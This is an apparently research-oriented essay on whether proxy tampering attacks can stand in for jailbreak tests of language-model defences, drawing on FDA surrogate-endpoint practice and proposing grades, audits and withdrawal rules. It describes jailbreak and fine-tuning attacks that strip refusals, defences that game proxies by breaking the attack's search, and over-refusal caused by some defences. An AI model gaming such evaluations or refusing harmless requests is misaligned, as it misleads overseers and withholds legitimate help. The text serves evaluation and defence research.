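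Chen and colleagues argue that the usual training teaches the model to resist only one kind of harmful behaviour, because each disturbance pushes it towards a fixed harmful answer. Their method instead searches for many disturbances that change the model's behaviour in different ways. Some of these made the model respond in code, although the researchers hadn't shown it any code-based jailbreaks. Training with this method lowered the CodeChameleon score to 6. In a separate test, 64 disturbances chosen for their variety protected the model as well as all 512, which suggests that variety matters more than quantity.

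A fine-tuning attack could miss this kind of improvement entirely. Hossain and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had undergone latent adversarial training and found no clear reduction in harmfulness after tampering. Someone who used fine-tuning as a proxy for jailbreaks might therefore reject a defence that makes jailbreaks much less successful.

Training on a proxy makes a pass weaker evidence that a defence is robust, but it may also make robust defences more common. Suppose that without such training, 20 of 100 candidate defences are robust. If 18 of the robust ones and 8 of the 80 weak ones pass the proxy, 69% of those that pass are robust. Now suppose all the developers train on the proxy, and every robust defence passes. If 70 defences are robust and 20 of the 30 weak ones pass, the robust share of those that pass rises to 78%. If only 30 are robust and 50 of the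 70 weak ones pass, it falls to 38%. The evaluator can't tell from the proxy results which situation applies.

### Telling robustness from gaming

The evaluator can learn more by strengthening the proxy, repairing its search, running held-out jailbreaks and measuring general ability. These are the results to expect:

| What the defence or developer did | Stronger or repaired proxy | Held-out jailbreaks | General ability |
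|---|---|---|---|
| Removed a weakness that the attacks share | Still succeeds less | Succeed less | Mostly kept |
| Trained only against attacks like the proxy | May still succeed less | Change little | Mostly kept |
| Made the attack's search fail | Succeeds again | Change little | Mostly kept |
| Made the model ruin itself when tuned | Succeeds if the search avoids the damage | Change little | Kept until someone tunes the model |
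| Chose a weak attack | Succeeds again | Change little | Mostly kept |
| Damaged the model | Still succeeds less | May succeed less | Lost before any attack |

Only the held-out jailbreaks can show whether a defence removed a shared weakness or merely learned to resist the proxy. Athalye et al. show how limited such resistance can be. An image classifier trained against small changes to each pixel kept 47% accuracy under attack, and its gradients showed no sign of masking. The protection was real but much weaker when the changes were limited in a different way. An evaluator should therefore include jailbreaks that, like CodeChameleon, work very differently from the attacks used in training.

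### How well the countermeasures work

Keeping an attack secret stops developers from training on it directly. When Che and colleagues tested their bound, the UK AI Security Institute's secret attack exposed four more exceptions than the public attacks did. But the evaluator has to keep the right thing secret. SpecDef would probably slow a secret fine-tuning attack as much as a public one, so hiding the learning rate or the examples would not have revealed the problem, but testing with a secret set of jailbreaks would have.

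Keeping an attack secret also becomes less effective as developers receive more results. If a useless defence has a 10% chance of passing, a developer who submits 20 independent versions has an 88% chance that at least one will pass. Evaluators can limit the number of submissions and test the final version on new requests. Another drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't check whether the attack is any good.

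Outside testers have a strong record of finding weaknesses that developers missed. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and others, which found that developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. Independent teams found that the best defences resisted only several hundred. Outside testers may prefer dramatic failures, but a successful attack that others can repeat is convincing whatever the tester's motives. A failed attack is less convincing because it may reflect the tester's limited skill, computing budget or access.

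Fixes also need outside testing. TAR's developers found that biology text had contaminated the data meant to preserve the first version's harmless knowledge, so they removed that text and released an update. The update no longer revealed dangerous knowledge when Qi and colleagues asked it questions in chat format, but it often gave nonsensical answers to basic biology questions.

An evaluator can rotate proxies to make it risky for a developer to train against only a few. Suppose the evaluator has five proxies and draws two at random after the developer has submitted the final model. A developer who trained against three of the five has a 70% chance of facing at least one unfamiliar proxy. Five versions of fine-tuning would add little protection, because one change to the weights could block them all. A pool that included abliteration would have been harder for SEAM to pass. The evaluator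 must also calibrate each proxy separately against held-out jailbreaks, because a 40-point cut on one may mean something different on another.

If the pool is varied enough, training against all of it may be a good outcome, for the reasons Chen and colleagues give, but the evaluator would still need new attacks to confirm this.

A limit on lost ability rules out defences that pass by breaking the model, but only if the loss is measured against the undefended model. Before any attack, TAR lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score from about 45% to 18%, and Qi and colleagues found a larger drop in school-level mathematics, from 74% to 5%. A rule that let each attack remove a tenth of the model's *remaining* ability would not have counted this damage.

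An ability test should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because a model can resist jailbreaks simply by refusing too much. Latent adversarial training barely changed general exam scores, but in Chen and colleagues' tests Qwen's refusal rate on such requests rose from 6% to 22%, and Llama's rose from 10% to 38%. No ability test would expose SpecDef, which leaves the model's answers unchanged.

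Revalidation is the most direct answer to the three added defences. The evaluator runs held-out jailbreaks on defences built after the proxy became known and checks whether the results fall inside the old prediction intervals. Testing every new defence this way would take most of the effort the proxy saves, so testing a random sample is a reasonable compromise. If one new defence in five is gamed, a sample of three has a 49% chance of including at least one gamed defence, and a sample of ten has an 89% chance.

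The sample has to be random because developers would otherwise volunteer their best defences. The held-out jailbreaks also need replacing once developers have had a chance to train on them, or they will become another proxy that developers can game.

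## Deciding on proxy evidence and checking it after release

After an evaluator tests a proxy, someone has to decide what a good result allows a developer to do. The FDA makes a similar decision about drugs. It grades surrogate endpoints by the evidence behind them, and a weaker grade supports only conditional approval.

### The FDA's three grades

FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* describes three grades of surrogate endpoint. A *candidate* surrogate is still under evaluation. A *reasonably likely* surrogate has a strong rationale from biology or population studies, but too little clinical data to count as validated. A *validated* surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that changing it produces a specific benefit. The FDA accepts validated surrogates in place of the clinical outcome, for example systolic blood pressure in place of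 strokes.

A reasonably likely surrogate can support only *accelerated approval*, which began in 1992 in response to the HIV/AIDS crisis. The drug must treat a serious condition, and its maker must run a *confirmatory trial* to check that patients benefit. If they don't, the FDA can withdraw the approval. No formula separates the grades, and the FDA called the choice "inevitably a matter of judgment" when it explained the rule.

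### How many early approvals held up

Four counts give similar results. Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* (2026) covers approvals up to December 2025, except vaccines and gene and cell therapies. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* covers 344 approvals up to December 2024. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* follows 167 cancer uses approved between 1992 and 2022. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports on 46 cancer uses approved between 2013 and 2017, all with at least five years for their trials.

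| Approvals counted | Converted to full approval | Withdrawn | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most types of drug, to 2025 | 60% | 14% | 26% |
| 344 approvals, to 2024 | 54% | 13% | 32% |
| 167 cancer uses | 61% | 19% | 20% |
| 46 cancer uses | 63% | 22% | 15% |

Among approvals with a final decision, 19% to 26% were withdrawn. Not every withdrawal means the surrogate was wrong. In Ronnebaum's count, 8% of all approvals were withdrawn for lack of benefit, 3% because nobody ran the trial, and 2% for safety reasons.

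Conversion to full approval doesn't prove that the surrogate was right, either. In the study of 46 cancer uses, 63% gained full approval, but AACR (2024) reports that only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials. Inside Precision Medicine's *Most Cancer Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval Do Not Improve Survival* says that conversions typically rested on further surrogates, such as the time before a tumour grows. An evaluator would make the same mistake by calling a fine-tuning attack confirmed after checking it against a latent attack, which is another surrogate.

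A wrong approval can also last for years. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) describes a drug that the FDA approved in June 2020 because it shrank tumours. In the confirmatory trial, median survival was 8.7 months on the drug and 10.7 months on standard chemotherapy. The FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September 2026, but the drug kept its approval for a different use, which a separate trial had supported.

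In 2022, federal inspectors found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished trials had trials past their original completion dates, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026). Congress then let the FDA require that a trial be under way before approval, gave it a faster way to withdraw drugs, and made companies report progress every 180 days instead of every year. But many of the studies the FDA orders after approval are still behind schedule or overdue, according to *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* (Hilzenrath, 2026).

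### A proposed scale for proxy attacks

Proxy attacks have no official grades. The scale below is a proposal modelled on the FDA's, and its numerical cut-offs are judgements, not findings.

| Grade | Evidence needed | What a good result could support |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | The attack works on the undefended model and on a model with a known hidden ability, and there is a reason to think it exploits the same weakness as jailbreaks | Comparing defences in research, and choosing which models need extra testing |
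| Reasonably likely | The claim holds for at least 14 independent defences of one class, on several base models, against families of jailbreak left out of the design and attackers who adapt | Releasing a closed model with monitoring, while experts test it fully |
| Validated | The claim holds for at least 59 such defences, and also against jailbreaks that appeared after the proxy was fixed | Releasing a closed model on the proxy alone, with random audits |

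The cut-offs come from the bounding claim. If an evaluator tests 14 independent defences and finds no exceptions, the 95% upper limit on the exception rate is 19%. With 59 defences and no exceptions, it is just below 5%. For a predictive claim, the evaluator would also need prediction intervals narrow enough to be useful, and the new defence's effect on the proxy would have to exceed the surrogate threshold effect.

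Each grade applies to one claim, one class of defence and one kind of jailbreak, much as the drug Zepzelca lost one approved use and kept another. On this scale, fine-tuning on biology papers is still a candidate for bounding what jailbreaks can extract from unlearned models. Che and colleagues tested it on eight unlearning methods, all applied to the same base model, and found at least one exception.

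The middle grade needs more caution for model releases than in medicine. The FDA limits accelerated approval to severe conditions with few treatments, so the patients who take the risk also stand to gain. But the victims of a misused model may gain nothing from its early release. A developer has a better argument for releasing early if the new model would replace one that is easier to jailbreak.

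The middle grade also depends on the company being able to reverse its decision. A company can switch off a closed model or restrict access to it, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The table therefore offers "release now and confirm later" only for closed models.

The people whom Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed expected drugs with a large effect on the surrogate to do better in confirmatory trials than drugs with a small one, which suggests asking for a proxy result well past the threshold. They also distrusted accelerated approval as a "salvage option" for drugs that had failed to earn full approval. A congressional investigation raised the possibility that it was used this way for Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2021 despite weak evidence that it helped patients. Under a matching rule for AI, a developer whose model failed a jailbreak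 test couldn't fall back on a favourable proxy result.

### What a success shows and what a failure shows

A successful tampering attack on an open-weight model is direct evidence of risk, because attackers can run the same attack. The evaluator only has to check that the attack drew out the capability using resources that real attackers could obtain.

For a closed model, the same success shows only that the model still has the capability. Someone might reach it by stealing the weights or using a fine-tuning service, but a person typing prompts might not. Fine-tuning works on almost every model whose only defence is refusal training, so its success is little evidence of how easily a particular model can be jailbroken. The developer does learn that safety depends on the refusals and filters, which then need testing with real jailbreaks.

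A failed attack is harder to interpret. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if a system must be able to do the proxy task to do the dangerous one. That condition did not hold for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, because a prompt that supplied a biology paper gave them another route to the danger.

Some invented numbers show how much validation matters. Suppose that 40 of 100 closed models are vulnerable to jailbreaks that will appear within a year:

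| | Strong proxy | Weak proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on vulnerable models | 38 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Succeeds on resistant models | 18 of 60 | 18 of 60 |
| Models on which it fails | 44 | 62 |
| Share of those that are vulnerable | 5% | 32% |

A failed attack lowers the chance that a model is vulnerable from 40% to 5% with the strong proxy, but only to 32% with the weak one. Without validation, the evaluator doesn't know whether their proxy is strong or weak.

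Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Outside experts would review those assumptions, and development would halt if the justification were inadequate. Few proxy attacks could meet that standard today, so the halting rule would be very strict. Publishing the assumptions would be useful even without the halting rule, because readers could see whether a developer was claiming a ranking, a prediction or a bound.

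### What developers and regulators do now

OpenAI used a tampering attack to help decide whether to release gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that attackers could fine-tune the model to make it more harmful, so testing only the released version would not be enough.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the attack in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to 0% while preserving its general ability. For biology, they also trained it to search the web and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with deliberate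 errors for it to find.

On one set of long biology questions, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above human experts. An evaluator who looked only at refusals would have learned almost nothing about what an attacker could get from the model.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3, an earlier closed model, by one point on one and did worse on the other three. On a separate group of tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two did about equally well on average. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach it either, and the findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

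This was a sensible test for open weights, but it came close to measuring the threat itself and wasn't a low-cost proxy. Its main weakness is that the weights stay public while fine-tuning methods improve, so a result from 2025 doesn't set an upper bound on what an attacker could do with them later.

As a proxy for the closed model, Wallace and colleagues used a *helpful-only* version of o3, one without the training to refuse. They treated it as an upper bound on what jailbreaks could achieve, including attacks that split a harmful task into harmless-looking parts. The reasoning is that jailbreaks work by getting past refusals, and a helpful-only model doesn't refuse. But a clever prompt can also improve a model's answers, as it did for the undefended model in Che and colleagues' tests. So a helpful-only model gives a convincing upper bound only if evaluators also put serious effort into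 prompting it.

Developers were still using helpful-only models in 2026. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a test of whether the model could run a campaign of harmful influence by itself. The helpful-only version lacked the ability by a wide margin, and the fully trained version refused. The helpful-only result is the stronger evidence, because a future jailbreak might undo the refusals but would be less likely to supply a missing ability. If the helpful-only version had succeeded, Anthropic would have had to rely on refusals and filters, and a helpful-only test can't measure how well those work.

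The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include fine-tuning and should match what realistic misusers could do. The code is voluntary and gives developers one way to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Because it sets a standard of effort, a developer could meet it with an excellent fine-tuning attack and still not know whether the attack's failure predicts that jailbreaks will fail.

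The code also requires outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says that a developer can skip them if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, which depends partly on the two models having comparable benchmark scores. Such scores are weak evidence about jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues found that models trained on the same text in the same way can break on different prompts.

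### Why relying on a proxy hides its failures

While validating a proxy, researchers run both the proxy and the jailbreaks on every model. Once developers trust the proxy, they have a reason to skip the expensive jailbreak tests on models that pass. If they skip them, they will have no outcome data on the models where a misleading proxy does harm.

Schultzberg shows that a company that adopts product changes based on an offline test can be left unable to tell how often those changes fail. Once it starts using the test, the company runs live experiments only on changes with middling scores. The data from those experiments are compatible with any failure rate among the high-scoring changes, from 0% to 100%, and more data of the same kind would not help.

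In his simulation, the offline test worked well for six rounds. From the seventh, any true gain of more than 2 points on the test reduced the expected benefit to users, as might happen if developers had learned to game the test. The company had promised that at most 10% of the changes it adopted without an experiment would fail to help. That rate rose to 31%, or about 6 failed changes per round. A monitor of the remaining experiments detected the problem in only 1.7% of runs.

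Schultzberg's remedy is to pick some of the high-scoring changes at random and run experiments on them anyway. When the company audited 40% of them, it detected the problem in 96% of runs, typically three or four rounds after it began. It also mattered what the company did with the audits:

| Policy | Bad changes adopted after the break, per run |
|---|---|
| No audits | 59 |
| Use the audits to update the formula | 31 |
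| Use the audits as an alarm, and return to full testing when it sounds | 23 |

Updating the formula let the company keep adopting changes based on a test that no longer worked, and the share of those changes that failed to help rose to 36%.

Unlike Schultzberg's product changes, jailbreaks yield some outcome data without an audit, because people attack released models and publish what works. But they favour famous models, some keep their methods secret, and few report the attacks that failed. A model with no published jailbreaks may be robust or may have attracted little interest.

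In medicine, Friends of Cancer Research notes that patients become harder to recruit for a confirmatory trial once they can get the drug outside it, which is one reason to start the trial before approval. A developer should likewise set aside the money, the testers and a copy of the model before release.

### What an audit would involve

The most thorough audit is full red-teaming, in which experts attack a model that passed the proxy. They need time to adapt to its defences and a budget like a serious attacker's. They should attack both the complete system and the model without its filters, since a good filter could hide a proxy's mistake. It would also help to include some models that failed the proxy without telling the testers which ones, because people may try less hard against a model they believe is safe.

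In a second kind of audit, the developer archives each model that passed the proxy test, along with its filters and settings, and tries new jailbreaks on it every few months. This is the closest an evaluator can get to measuring the true endpoint, because these attacks did not exist at the time of the proxy test. Testers should be free to adapt each attack to the model, since replaying it unchanged would understate the danger.

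The number of models to audit depends on the proxy's grade and on how many models are released on it. Accelerated approval requires a confirmatory trial for every drug. Similarly, every model released on a proxy graded "reasonably likely" should get a full audit. For a validated proxy, auditing a random share could be enough. If 20 models pass and 6 of them are vulnerable, auditing 8 at random has a 98% chance of including at least one of the 6. If only 4 models pass and one is vulnerable, auditing 2 has a 50% chance of including it. A developer with few releases should therefore audit them all or pool its audits with other developers'. Schultzberg's figure of 40% came from a company with 150 proposed changes per round, and he leaves the best rate open.

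Audits can also correct the proxy's average error. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, study AI models that predict patients' outcomes from measurements such as heart recordings. They explain that nobody can test whether such a prediction captures a treatment's full effect without seeing some real outcomes, but that a small number of outcomes can correct the bias. For proxy attacks, the simplest version is:

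corrected average = average predicted jailbreak success, all models + average (actual − predicted), audited models

Suppose the proxy predicts an average jailbreak success rate of 10% across 50 models. Audits of 10 models chosen at random find rates averaging 6 points higher than predicted, so the corrected average for all 50 is 16%. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of 8 points, the 95% interval for that average runs from about 10% to 22%. The correction applies to the group average and could still be badly wrong for any one model.

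### When to withdraw trust

An evaluator should write the withdrawal rules before the first audit, when nobody yet has a result to defend. These rules are also a proposal:

- **Too many exceptions to a bound.** If the true exception rate were 5%, two or more exceptions in five audits would occur only about 2% of the time. That is enough to suspend the claim. One exception should start an investigation, with fresh requests and human labels to rule out a judge's mistake.
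- **Predictions that are too optimistic.** The proxy loses its grade if audited models are jailbroken more often than predicted by a margin that chance can't explain. Errors in the safe direction call for recalibration, not withdrawal.
- **A new family of jailbreak.** If it defeats archived models that passed, the grade should no longer cover that family.
- **Defences built around the proxy.** They form a new class, for which the proxy starts again as a candidate.
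- **A badly run attack.** If a longer warm-up or a better search makes a failed attack succeed, every earlier pass that used the same settings is in doubt.
- **A late audit.** The permission to release on the proxy should lapse on a fixed date unless the audit is complete. Otherwise a developer could gain by delaying it.

When a proxy is suspended, the decisions based on it should also be reopened. The developer of a closed model can limit access, add filters and run the full jailbreak tests it skipped. The developer of an open-weight model can warn users and stop distributing the weights, but copies already downloaded will remain in use.

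Developers sometimes revise a judgement in public. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic made that judgement after the incidents, based on the evidence as a whole. A withdrawal rule fixed in advance would leave a developer less room to explain away an inconvenient audit.
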